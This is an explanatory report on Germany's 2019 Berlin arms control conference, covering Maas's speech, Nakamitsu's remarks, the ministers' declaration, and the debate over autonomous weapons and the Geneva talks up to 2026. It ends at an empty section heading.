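# The 2019 Berlin conference "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control": purpose, participants and agenda

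## Why Germany called the conference

"2019. Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control" was an international conference on what new military technologies mean for arms control. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, hosted it at the Federal Foreign Office in Berlin on 15 March 2019. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, listed the event for 14 and 15 March, but other accounts give only 15 March. *Regulating new military technologies* (Liechtenstein, 2019) puts attendance at some 450 diplomats and experts. The discussions covered autonomous weapons, cyber operations, biotechnology and missiles. According to the conference's statement of purpose, reproduced by the foundation ICT4Peace, new weapons "may call into question the effectiveness of existing arms control arrangements".

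### Arms control in early 2019

Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession or use of weapons, together with the measures that make those limits credible, such as inspections and data exchanges. It overlaps with disarmament, but two rivals can practise arms control while keeping most of their weapons, as long as each knows roughly what the other has and neither gains much by striking first.

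The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a new rule. Germany had worked there since 2014 to regulate lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to the German Federal Foreign Office. LAWS, which campaigners call killer robots, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but still lacks an effective system for checking that its members comply, as Shaw, Herzog and Potter noted in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026).

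The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, unlike the two conventions, was in immediate danger. In this 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles, and both sides had finished destroying theirs by 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. These missiles reach their targets sooner than intercontinental ones. The usual fear, PBS reported, is that leaders would have no time to find out that a launch warning was false.

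From 2014 the US State Department accused Russia of developing a land-based cruise missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. On 2 February 2019 the White House suspended American obligations and gave the required six months' notice. It said this followed nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings. When the delegates met in Berlin, the treaty had about four and a half months left.

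The other worry was New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear weapons each (Drozdenko, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, 2026). The treaty was due to expire in 2021, and Liechtenstein reported concern that the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty would make an extension less likely. If both treaties ended, no binding agreement would limit the two largest nuclear arsenals.

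Germany was party to neither treaty and could not keep them in force, yet it lay within range of the missiles that the INF Treaty had removed. But it gained a new platform in January 2019, when it took a two-year seat on the UN Security Council, and it was to preside over the Council in April.

### From New York to Berlin

Before Maas, German foreign minister Frank-Walter Steinmeier had also tried to revive arms control. In 2016, after Russia annexed Crimea, he launched an initiative that concentrated on conventional forces and on the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), as Mölling and Schütz recount in *German Leadership in Arms Control*.

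In his address to the UN General Assembly on 28 September 2018, Maas said that common rules had to keep pace with technical development and asked other states to support a German initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons (*Speech by Foreign Minister Maas at the general debate*, 2018). He also warned of a "multipolar" arms race that would make the old balance of terror look harmless. These remarks took up a few lines of a long speech on Syria, Ukraine, Iran, the climate and UN reform. *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'* (Shalal, 2019) reports that the German government had endorsed a ban in its coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018, although by March 2019 Maas was pursuing a non-binding declaration instead.

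Maas broadened the subject over the next three months. In November, before a trip to Beijing, he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that he would press China to accept tighter arms control, and he now named space weapons as well as autonomous ones (Space Daily, *Berlin to press China on 'space, robotic weapons' rules*, 2018). On 1 December he announced a disarmament initiative in the *Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung*, saying that weapons were no longer only about rockets and bombs "but also about bits and bytes" (translation from 21stCenTech, *The Fear of AI-Controlled and Other New Weapons Technology*, 2018). On 27 December he told the news agency dpa that the whole international community, not just Washington and Moscow, should build a new arms control architecture covering both nuclear weapons and autonomous combat systems (reported in English by Sputnik International, 2018).

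Mölling and Schütz describe the initiative as a response to the American and Russian announcements about leaving the INF Treaty. That is only partly consistent with the dates, because Maas spoke at the UN some weeks before Trump's announcement. The treaty's troubles more plausibly explain why Germany's aims grew from a campaign against one kind of weapon in September to a call for a new arms control architecture in December.

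In Hamburg on 21 May 2019, Maas said he had hosted the conference partly "to send the political message that Germany is addressing these issues" (*Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the event "Global Arms Control"*, 2019). He also wanted expertise. The 2018 coalition agreement had promised academic peace research a stronger role, and in Hamburg Maas announced up to one million euros from the Foreign Office budget, in 2019 and the years after, for a project on arms control and emerging technologies at IFSH.

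### The argument of the opening speech

Maas built his case in Berlin on the life of the German chemist Fritz Haber. Haber's research on ammonia synthesis made it possible to mass-produce fertiliser and saved countless people from starvation. He also helped the German military use chlorine and phosgene in the First World War. According to contemporaries, he hoped that gas would end the war sooner and so spare lives. In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, Maas (2019) said that the burial grounds of Flanders show how wrong Haber was.

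Maas first concluded from this that good and harm come from the same research, and that stifling it could not be the answer. He argued on economic grounds that holding back technical development would be "fatal" for a high-technology country that depends on exports. The issue for him was whether people controlled technology or were controlled by it. Any rule that kept people in control would have to apply to weapons and their uses without restricting the underlying science.

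That is harder than the example suggests. A state could give up phosgene shells and keep its fertiliser plants, but the same software or gene-synthesis tool may serve both military and civilian purposes. Shaw and colleagues, drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, point out that restraint becomes harder when these uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. Maas said that new technologies spread more easily than conventional weapons and are easier to misuse, because a hacker needs little more than a computer and a dangerous pathogen is much harder to guard than a munitions depot. But he did not say how a government could control these technologies without slowing related civilian work.

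He was most alarmed that rules had, in his words, "almost always responded too late". States prohibited poison gas in 1925, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers, and combatants in Syria were violating even that prohibition. So the question for 2019 was whether governments could this time act in advance.

A declaration adopted at The Hague in 1899, which Germany accepted, had already forbidden projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gases. Its drafters had described the weapon too narrowly, and at Ypres in 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned blinding laser weapons before armies had widely adopted them. Maas's "almost always" leaves room for such cases, but they suggest that acting early is not enough, because the drafters must also define a weapon whose final form nobody knows yet.

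The idea was still in use in 2026, when Shaw and colleagues called it anticipatory arms control, meaning restraint agreed before a technology arrives in forms that are already militarised or hard to restrict. They were concerned with artificial intelligence and argued that its most important effects may appear in the systems it changes rather than in objects that anyone can count or ban.

Maas also said it was historically wrong to claim that arms control has no place in times of tension. He argued that rivals had turned to arms control because it contained their rivalry and protected shared interests, and he described it as "realpolitik in the best sense of the word". The INF Treaty supports his argument, since Washington and Moscow concluded it during the Cold War.

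Maas's last general claim was that treaties between two powers no longer fit the world. He told the audience that prospects for the INF Treaty were bleak, partly because neither Moscow nor Washington wanted to be constrained while China, North Korea, India and Pakistan armed themselves, above all with land-based medium-range missiles. The White House had justified its withdrawal by citing Russia's violation. Both explanations can be true, but if Maas was right, Russian compliance alone might not have saved the treaty. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands still opened the conference by urging Moscow to return to "complete and verifiable compliance", according to the report that Fox News carried. Maas thought the treaty's design was out of date, but it was reasonable to defend it when nothing was ready to replace it. He then presented what Arms Control Today's *Germany Seeks Control for New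 Weapons* (2019) called a four-part approach, with proposals on autonomous weapons, missiles, cyberspace and biotechnology.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, after one extension and without a successor. Russia dropped its self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in August 2025 (Liang, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, 2025). Germany has also changed course. In July 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced the purchase of American Tomahawk cruise missiles for stationing in Germany (ABC News, *Germany reaches deal with US to buy long-range Tomahawk missiles, Merz says*, 2026). The INF Treaty had barred the United States from fielding ground-launched Tomahawks.

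These events support Maas's diagnosis more than his remedy. He wanted China to take responsibility for strategic stability. The United States now also wants limits that cover more than Russia. After New START expired, a senior US official named the growth of China's nuclear stockpile as a priority for American arms control diplomacy. China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). China argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States, and that they should cut theirs first. In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin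 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The charge of Cold War thinking

Three months after the conference, Christian Mölling and Torben Schütz of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) argued that German thinking on arms control was stuck in the Cold War. The Foreign Office had paid for their research. Germans, they wrote, tend to treat arms control and disarmament as nearly the same and expect both to get rid of large numbers of weapons. The real purpose of arms control is to lower the risk of war by making military strategies more transparent and limiting the options an opponent finds most threatening.

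Mölling and Schütz's main example was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Counting these made sense when two alliances with similar armies faced each other. But they argued that military strength now comes from networks that link sensors, command posts and weapons. An air force's reach depends as much on tanker planes and electronic warfare aircraft as on fighters, and in Europe different countries often supply the different parts. A limit on fighters would not cover most of these capabilities. Mölling and Schütz said that Maas's initiative added new categories such as drones and hypersonic weapons but still focused on equipment. They also thought that its disarmament rhetoric raised exaggerated hopes at home and put off the EU and NATO partners that Germany would need.

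The speech of 15 March contains a partial reply. Maas rejected "the bilateral logic of the Cold War" and defended arms control as a way to contain rivalry, which is close to the purpose that his critics assign to it. He asked what transparency and disarmament could mean when the dangerous object is code that anyone can copy. His ideas on missiles, cyberspace and biotechnology concerned dialogue, norms and expert advice rather than numerical ceilings. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons comes closest to the approach that Mölling and Schütz criticised, because it singles out a class of weapon.

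But Maas meant something different by Cold War thinking than Mölling and Schütz did. He considered the number of parties at the table outdated, while they considered what arms control covered outdated. Maas barely addressed their point in his speech, because he divided the problem by technology and did not discuss how an armed force combines its technologies. He also did not mention NATO or deterrence in Berlin, but in Hamburg he said that deterrence would remain indispensable for the foreseeable future and that lasting peace also required building confidence and reducing risks. Mölling and Schütz also called for combining deterrence with these measures, but they added a condition that Maas did not state, that Germany should reach agreement with its closest allies before negotiating with Russia.

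## How the day was organised and who took part

Maas opened the conference on Friday morning, 15 March, with a few words for the victims of the overnight attack in New Zealand. He thanked two fellow foreign ministers, Margot Wallström of Sweden and Stef Blok of the Netherlands, for supporting the cause, and said the three would issue a political declaration that day. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, also spoke. In *Countering Challenges Affecting Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*, Nakamitsu (2019) mentioned a missile panel "later today", so she must have spoken before it.

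### The sessions and their partners

Each of the four themes had its own session and a "thematic partner", a research institute responsible for it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) named all four partners in its account of the day. The last column of the table lists the UN bodies that, according to Nakamitsu, were already discussing each subject.

| Theme | Thematic partner | UN forum in March 2019 |
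|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), Berlin | Group of Governmental Experts under the CCW |
| Cyber operations | International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), London | A 25-member expert group, and a working group open to all UN members |
| Biotechnology | SIPRI, Stockholm | Meetings of Experts under the BWC |
| Missiles | Foundation for Strategic Research (FRS), Paris | None |

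Participants could hope to contribute ideas to existing talks on autonomous weapons, cyber operations and biotechnology. There were no such talks on missiles, which helps to explain why Maas used his speech to propose a new international dialogue. Nakamitsu's office and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research had recently published a study of hypersonic weapons, in which they made the case for multilateral discussion. She hoped that the Berlin panel would take this up.

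More is known about the biotechnology session than about the other three. SIPRI launched a report on the convergence of biology with other new technologies, and then Sibylle Bauer, SIPRI's director of studies for armament and disarmament, moderated the discussion. Liechtenstein reported that an SWP study on autonomous weapons was displayed alongside the conference. SIPRI published photographs of the three ministers at its booth.

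The organisers also produced a programme and a conference reader. ICT4Peace linked to both and called the reader excellent, but neither appears to be publicly available any longer. Nor does a report by Nicolas Arboleda, the president of Student/Young Pugwash UK, who attended for British Pugwash, part of an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament. The remaining sources are speeches, press reports and short notices from people who attended. They do not include session times, the names of most panellists or any minutes.

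It is unclear whether the four sessions ran in parallel or one after another. Arboleda's report covered all four themes, which would have been easier if he could attend each session in turn. But the two ICT4Peace representatives said they took part in the biotechnology discussions in particular, which may mean they had to choose between sessions.

SIPRI, British Pugwash and ICT4Peace all date the conference to 15 March alone, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) calls it "day-long". The IFSH notice lists an extra day, which may reflect a reception or preparatory meeting the evening before, but no account mentions one.

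### Who attended

The 2019 conference had 450 participants, according to Liechtenstein. DW (2019) supports that figure and lists politicians as well as diplomats and experts. An undated article by the IFSH researchers Graef and Kütt, *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office*, reports more than 1,000 participants and four large workshops before the main event. It almost certainly describes the second conference, in November 2020, because Maas said in his speech there that it was bringing together 1,000 experts.

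Only about a dozen of these people appear by name in the surviving accounts. Besides the three ministers and Nakamitsu, they include the SIPRI researchers Bauer, Vincent Boulanin, Kolja Brockmann and Filippa Lentzos. Regina Surber and Daniel Stauffacher represented ICT4Peace and the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology, and Arboleda represented British Pugwash. Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, attended with German campaigners who are not named in the campaign's report.

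The press coverage also mentions people who may not have attended the conference. Cyprus Mail's *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says* (2019) quotes Kathleen Lawand, who headed the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, but does not make clear whether she was there. She told Reuters that regulation was urgent but that weakened multilateral organisations made it hard to achieve.

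Maas said that a new start needed parliamentarians, government representatives, think tanks, researchers, military experts and industry to work side by side, but none of the accounts names any military officer, company or member of parliament as attending. The closest to a named industry participant is BDI, the main German industry association, whose members include the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots describes a meeting between Wareham and a BDI representative during the same period, but does not say it took place at the conference.

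The accounts also name no American, Russian or Chinese participants, although diplomats from those countries' Berlin embassies could easily have been among the 450 attendees. If any of them spoke, reporters did not record it. This gap matters because Maas was appealing to their governments. According to the Cyprus Mail, the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea had said in November 2018 that they would not back negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The speakers quoted in the accounts mostly agreed already that new rules were necessary.

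### Nakamitsu's case for a different approach

Nakamitsu shared Maas's view that rules were falling behind technology, and explained why in more detail. She said that disarmament had always been partly about managing the military use of new science. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly dealt with the discovery of atomic energy and sought to eliminate atomic weapons. She then gave four reasons why recent technologies are different.

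The first was that powerful technology now spreads through a networked society, and criminals and terrorists find it easier than ever to understand and use. Arms control treaties bind governments, so they affect such groups only if each government passes and enforces its own laws.

She also pointed out that computing, communications and artificial intelligence are general-purpose technologies. She said that trying to control their military use is less like nuclear arms control than like confronting the weaponisation of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Nuclear negotiators could at least count missiles and track scarce materials.

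Her third reason was that civilian companies, rather than traditional military contractors, develop much of this technology for non-military purposes. A defence ministry that knows everything about its own weapons programmes may still fail to anticipate new developments. Finally, Nakamitsu thought that new weapons might change the nature, speed and scale of destruction and disruption. She admitted that much of this was still unpredictable.

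This last reason is the least convincing as a contrast with the past, because aircraft and nuclear weapons also transformed warfare. The other three describe real difficulties, but they fit some of the conference's four themes better than others. They fit cyber operations and artificial intelligence very well, biotechnology fairly well and hypersonic missiles least. A hypersonic missile is an expensive military object that governments order and that inspectors could in principle count. Older methods of arms control should therefore work better for missiles than for anything else on the agenda, yet missiles were the only subject without a UN process. The obstacle there was more political than technical. Nakamitsu said that key states seemed uninterested even in preserving existing agreements, and that the pursuit of hypersonic weapons was undermining the prospects for a successor to New START.

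She wanted governments to consider a broad range of responses, from self-regulation, through political measures such as transparency and confidence-building (steps like notifications and data exchanges that make states less likely to misread each other), to legally binding instruments "if required". She expected that governments would have to combine several of these, but she did not say which combination suited which technology. For autonomous weapons, however, she repeated UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a ban.

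Nakamitsu wanted governments to talk more to companies and academics so that they would understand the problem better before choosing. Diplomats would learn what was technically possible, and engineers would learn what their work might lead to. She also proposed a thorough review of arms control measures that had worked in the past. Dialogue between armed forces and openness about new weapons had both helped during the Cold War and might help again. This usefully qualifies Maas's rejection of Cold War logic, since a method that two rivals invented may still work among five or six. Finally, she suggested using new technology for arms control itself, for example using sensor networks and better data analysis to check compliance.

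Nakamitsu complained that governments were looking at new technologies "in silos" and missing how they converge. The conference format had the same weakness, because each technology had its own session and institute. SIPRI's report on biology was an exception, since it also covered artificial intelligence, robotics and 3D printing. But there is no sign in the surviving accounts of a session on how an armed force might use all these technologies together. Mölling and Schütz found the same gap in German thinking three months later.

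### The declaration of the three ministers

Only Maas, Wallström and Blok put their names to the political declaration, although Jaura (2019), in *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons*, describes it as "emerging from the Berlin conference". The text was probably ready before the discussions began, so the 450 participants can hardly have influenced it. Maas announced it in his opening speech, and Fox News reported the same appeal to Moscow from the opening.

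In the passages Jaura quotes, the ministers said they were deeply worried about global security and the erosion of agreements on conventional and nuclear weapons. They were "especially concerned" about the INF Treaty and asked Russia to comply before August. They made no similar request to Washington in this passage.

The ministers then pledged to work together to strengthen existing arms control on biological, chemical, conventional and nuclear weapons. They wanted to analyse the good and bad effects of new technologies and identify where new rules were needed. They also wanted governments to develop a shared understanding of how technology might change warfare, and to cooperate more closely against the uncontrolled spread of weapons. They said all weapons must comply fully with existing international law, and called for more dialogue with scientists and industry to encourage ethical standards.

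The signatories mostly committed to studying and talking. The sentence on international law adds no new obligation, because states must already obey that law, but in it the signatories reject the idea that a new weapon might fall outside the law. None of the quoted commitments has a deadline, a budget or a procedure for checking progress. The declaration was not legally binding, so a later government in any of the three countries could drop it without breaking a treaty. It was also much vaguer than Maas's speech, in which he had asked for an international principle of human control over lethal weapons, a missile dialogue and a permanent expert body on biological risks. None of these appears in the commitments that Jaura reproduces.

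The three ministers' declaration covered arms control in general and was separate from the non-binding declaration on autonomous weapons that German diplomats were promoting as a compromise among major powers. The three signatory countries were easy partners for one another because all were members of the European Union and none had nuclear weapons or belonged to the INF Treaty. France, which was working with Germany on autonomous weapons in Geneva, did not sign.

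In October 2019, Maas still treated the declaration as a programme. He said in a speech published by the German Federal Foreign Office that he and his Swedish and Dutch colleagues had "outlined an ambitious arms control agenda" and were now putting it into practice. His examples were a UN Security Council debate on nuclear disarmament in April, the first since 2012, a conference on ending nuclear tests, and a forthcoming ministerial meeting in Berlin on nuclear disarmament. These were real diplomatic efforts, but they all concerned nuclear weapons, the oldest item on the agenda. On new technologies, he could point to the missile dialogue, which had grown out of his own proposal at the conference.

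### Later editions

The Foreign Office used the format again on 6 November 2020, when Maas spoke from home while in quarantine after contact with someone who had COVID-19. Ministers from the Czech Republic, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden joined him in calling for a stronger role for the European Union and suggested an EU process on the responsible military use of new technologies. At one of the four preparatory workshops, which Graef and Kütt ran, participants took up an idea close to Nakamitsu's and discussed how commercial satellite images, crowd-sourcing and open-source software could help verify agreements. The third edition, on 28 June 2024, was smaller and narrower, with 190 experts attending to discuss artificial intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024). The opening speakers were Fernando Arias,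 who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and Günter Sautter, the German government's commissioner for disarmament. Anja Dahlmann of IFSH moderated the discussion on nuclear weapons and told the final panel that artificial intelligence could help verify disarmament but could also speed up warfare and contribute to escalation. There is no record of a fourth edition by December 2026. The Foreign Office did host a separate NATO conference on arms control in March 2026, where a German speaker said that the era of treaty-based arms control was "more or less over, for now", according to the ministry's published text.

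## The session on autonomous weapons and AI

The best guides to the session on autonomous weapons are the opening speech and the study that SWP, its thematic partner, displayed alongside the conference.

Maas wanted states to accept "the principle of effective human control over all lethal weapons systems" as an international norm. He called this a major step towards a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons and wanted progress in Geneva before the end of the year. Seeking agreement on the principle before a ban made tactical sense, because governments that refused to discuss a ban might still agree that people should control weapons, and they would then find it harder to defend a weapon that nobody controls. But each government could endorse the principle and still decide for itself what counted as "effective".

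### Maas's objections to autonomous weapons

Maas objected on moral grounds that machines which kill "on the basis of anonymous datasets" attack human dignity and "the heart of our constitution". Article 1 of Germany's Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable, so the objection carried legal weight for a German minister.

The SWP study *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* (Dahlmann and Dickow 2019) gives the reasoning that Maas left out. A robot, unlike a person who kills in war, cannot understand what it means to take a life, so the human being it selects becomes a data point, an object. Better technology would not remove this objection, because a perfectly accurate machine would violate the dignity of its victims just as much, whether they were soldiers or civilians.

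An artillery shell does not understand death either, and the crew that fires it may never see the people it kills. Somebody decides to fire the shell, but somebody also decides to launch an autonomous drone, and may specify where it searches and what it looks for. The argument therefore depends on how closely a human decision must be tied to each death, which Maas did not address.

He also said that autonomous weapons can be manipulated, again without explaining how. Dahlmann and Dickow cite experiments in which researchers designed patterns that fooled image-recognition software. An enemy could try the same on a weapon that uses software to recognise targets, and a trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same program. The enemy could also attack the data links and command networks that support the weapons.

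Miscalculation can occur without enemy action. A machine-learning system finds patterns in its training data, and its behaviour becomes unpredictable if the battlefield differs from that data. The internet has plenty of civilian data but very little from combat. Engineers can generate artificial data, but these depend on assumptions about what a war looks like.

Manipulation and miscalculation are weaker grounds for a permanent ban than dignity, because engineers may reduce the first two problems. Some governments in Geneva already expected artificial intelligence to help their forces obey the laws of war. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes would have to reconsider if the weapons came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

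### How a flash war could start

Maas warned of "flash wars", meaning automatic escalations. The phrase recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9%, and prices recovered most of the loss within minutes.

Two hostile states could station armed drones along a border and allow them to return fire without human approval. If a sensor on one side mistakes a harmless manoeuvre for an attack, that side's drones fire. The other side's software correctly detects incoming fire, shoots back and calls in more drones. The first side is now under real attack, which makes the sensor's mistake look like a correct reading. Neither government could have tested this encounter beforehand, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

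The rules for responding determine whether fighting escalates, and the speed of the replies determines how far it goes before anyone can step in. In an invented example, suppose every reply is 20% larger than the action that provoked it and follows five seconds later. After two minutes there would have been 24 replies, the last about 80 times the size of the first shot (1.2 multiplied by itself 24 times). If an officer needed two minutes to check the facts and approve each reply, there would have been only one in that time. If each reply were instead 10% smaller than the action that provoked it, 24 replies would reduce the fighting to less than a tenth of its original size.

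Commanders might struggle to stop an exchange of fire, because a drone that can fight without a communications link may not receive the order, and whichever side stops first exposes its own forces to machines that are still firing. In 2010 a Chicago exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds and prices began to recover, but nobody has the authority to pause both sides of a battle.

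Maas called such escalations and arms races "virtually inevitable", which is too strong, because governments can program weapons to hold fire when in doubt or to answer with less force than they received. Dahlmann and Dickow wrote more cautiously that as machines become more autonomous, they act faster and become harder to predict, which might escalate a crisis. They thought that requiring human control over target selection would reduce the danger by slowing the machines down. That is a military disadvantage, since speed is one of the main reasons for buying such weapons. A government that expects its opponent to be faster will not want to accept this disadvantage alone, which is a good argument for an international rule.

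### What the SWP study asked of Germany

Dahlmann and Dickow defined LAWS in the usual way, but pointed out that some air defence systems already select and attack targets on their own in simple, clearly structured surroundings, whereas LAWS would do so in complex and changing ones. They preferred the phrase "weapon systems with autonomous functions", because the important question is which tasks the machine takes over from people.

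Dahlmann and Dickow illustrated this with the American procedure for attacking targets that emerge during an operation. Forces find a possible target, identify and locate it, track it, choose and approve a means of attack, strike, and assess the result. Software may perform only some of these steps, and several machines may divide the work. An officer may still give the final order after a program has filtered the information and suggested the options. Dahlmann and Dickow worried about such assistance systems because the officer may have no way of knowing how the program arrived at its suggestions. A rule that covers only the moment of firing would not address this problem.

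As they explain it, "meaningful human control" requires an operator who knows enough about the situation, can judge realistically what the weapon will do, and can change its actions while it selects and engages targets.

Their legal argument starts from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, keep harm in proportion to the military aim, and use force only where it is militarily necessary. These judgements depend on context, and nobody had found a way to turn them into rules for machines. Even if somebody did, a human would still have to decide, because the law addresses human beings. However, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by Bundestag researchers, concludes that autonomous weapons do not in principle violate international law, although anyone who uses them must meet the same obligations as with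 other weapons.

The study also covers the decision to use force, which governments may find easier when none of their own soldiers are at risk. However, Dahlmann and Dickow knew of no published empirical study on whether such weapons lower the military's own threshold for using force. They also expected verification to be difficult, because many of the components are civilian products and a software update can make an existing weapon more autonomous without any change that an inspector might see.

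Dahlmann and Dickow supported the German call for a ban on weapons outside human control, but they wanted the government to first say what it meant by human control, for example in a Ministry of Defence strategy document. They also recommended that EU member states adopt a common position that demanded human control or, preferably, proposed how to design it. The first recommendation addressed a gap in Maas's plan, since he was asking other countries to accept a principle that his own government had not yet defined.

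### A treaty or a declaration

Germany and France had proposed a non-binding political declaration in 2017. It would set out principles such as human control and explain how states should put them into practice. By early March 2019 there was still no draft.

Twenty-eight states had called for a ban, according to Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Austria, Brazil and Chile had formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument to guarantee "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets.

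The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea rejected treaty negotiations. The United States had argued that algorithms might one day distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people can. If so, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

China had told the other CCW members in April 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it did not ask for a ban on developing them. Human Rights Watch counted it among the countries investing heavily in weapons with less and less human control. The ban would also have covered only weapons that few armed forces would want, because China's diplomats, in a paper for the same meeting, described them as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn beyond what their makers expected.

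Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said before the conference that political declarations and other measures short of a treaty would be "insufficient". She told Germany to help negotiate a ban at once, outside the CCW if necessary. She cited as precedents the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which Germany had helped to negotiate. Both treaties came about after efforts in the CCW failed, and she argued that they worked well even though some major powers had not signed them.

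She could also cite public opinion. In a new Ipsos survey of 26 countries, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. In Germany, 72% were opposed, 14% were in favour and 14% were unsure. Of the German opponents, 77% said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 60% worried about technical failures. Dahlmann and Dickow warned that such surveys often contain leading questions and do not represent the world's population. Even taken at face value, the figures show opposition to the weapons, which Maas shared, but not whether a treaty or a declaration was the better way to stop them.

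German diplomats replied that rules would achieve little without the major military powers, which had ruled out a treaty. Germany had lowered its demands to a political declaration to accommodate the United States. But according to Dahlmann and Dickow, the United States had already explicitly opposed a political declaration of any kind in the CCW by the end of 2018.

Wareham's precedents had a weakness too. A landmine is easy to recognise, which helps campaigners stigmatise anyone who lays one, but a drone may look the same whether or not a person chooses its targets. Stigma also does not always last. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it.

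### The Geneva talks from 2019 to 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts met from 25 to 29 March 2019, ten days after the Berlin conference, but did not agree on a declaration or on treaty negotiations. It met again in August, and in November the member states adopted eleven guiding principles. These state that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, contain no prohibitions and set no minimum level of human control.

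Maas welcomed the eleven principles as progress towards an international norm. He had some reason to, because the United States and Russia had both joined the consensus. The campaigners did not accept the principles as a substitute for a treaty. The Berlin conference had little influence on them, since the expert group had drafted ten of the eleven in August 2018. The wording of the new principle, that interaction between people and machines "may take various forms", was much looser than Maas's "effective human control".

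The member states later gave the expert group until 2026 to work out elements of what they called a normative and operational framework. The Bundestag researchers, citing the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, describe a two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and would limit the targets, area and duration of use for the rest. The group agreed on a final report in September 2026 after negotiating through the night. Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign is now called, complained that the last hours had badly diluted three years of work.

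The CCW's review conference followed in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was a large majority of the convention's 128 members, but it was not enough because the convention decides by consensus. Løvold (2026) describes how the text became weaker in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the news agencies reported the same final result.

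| Stage | Task proposed for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

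Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Farge reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) that the agreement leaves open whether the future rules will be binding. Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by 2026. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Maas had given the same warning in Berlin, but by 2026 activists could point to armed drones that had already struck targets independently in a few conflicts.

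The UN General Assembly offers another route because it decides by majority. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and held consultations in New York in May 2025, but it has not produced a treaty. After the November result, some observers and former military officers told governments to consider a process outside the CCW.

Over these seven years, the major powers stayed in the talks and used their position to weaken the text, which counts against Germany's 2019 strategy. This does not prove the campaigners right, however, because nobody has yet tried a treaty without those powers.

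### Germany's position in 2026

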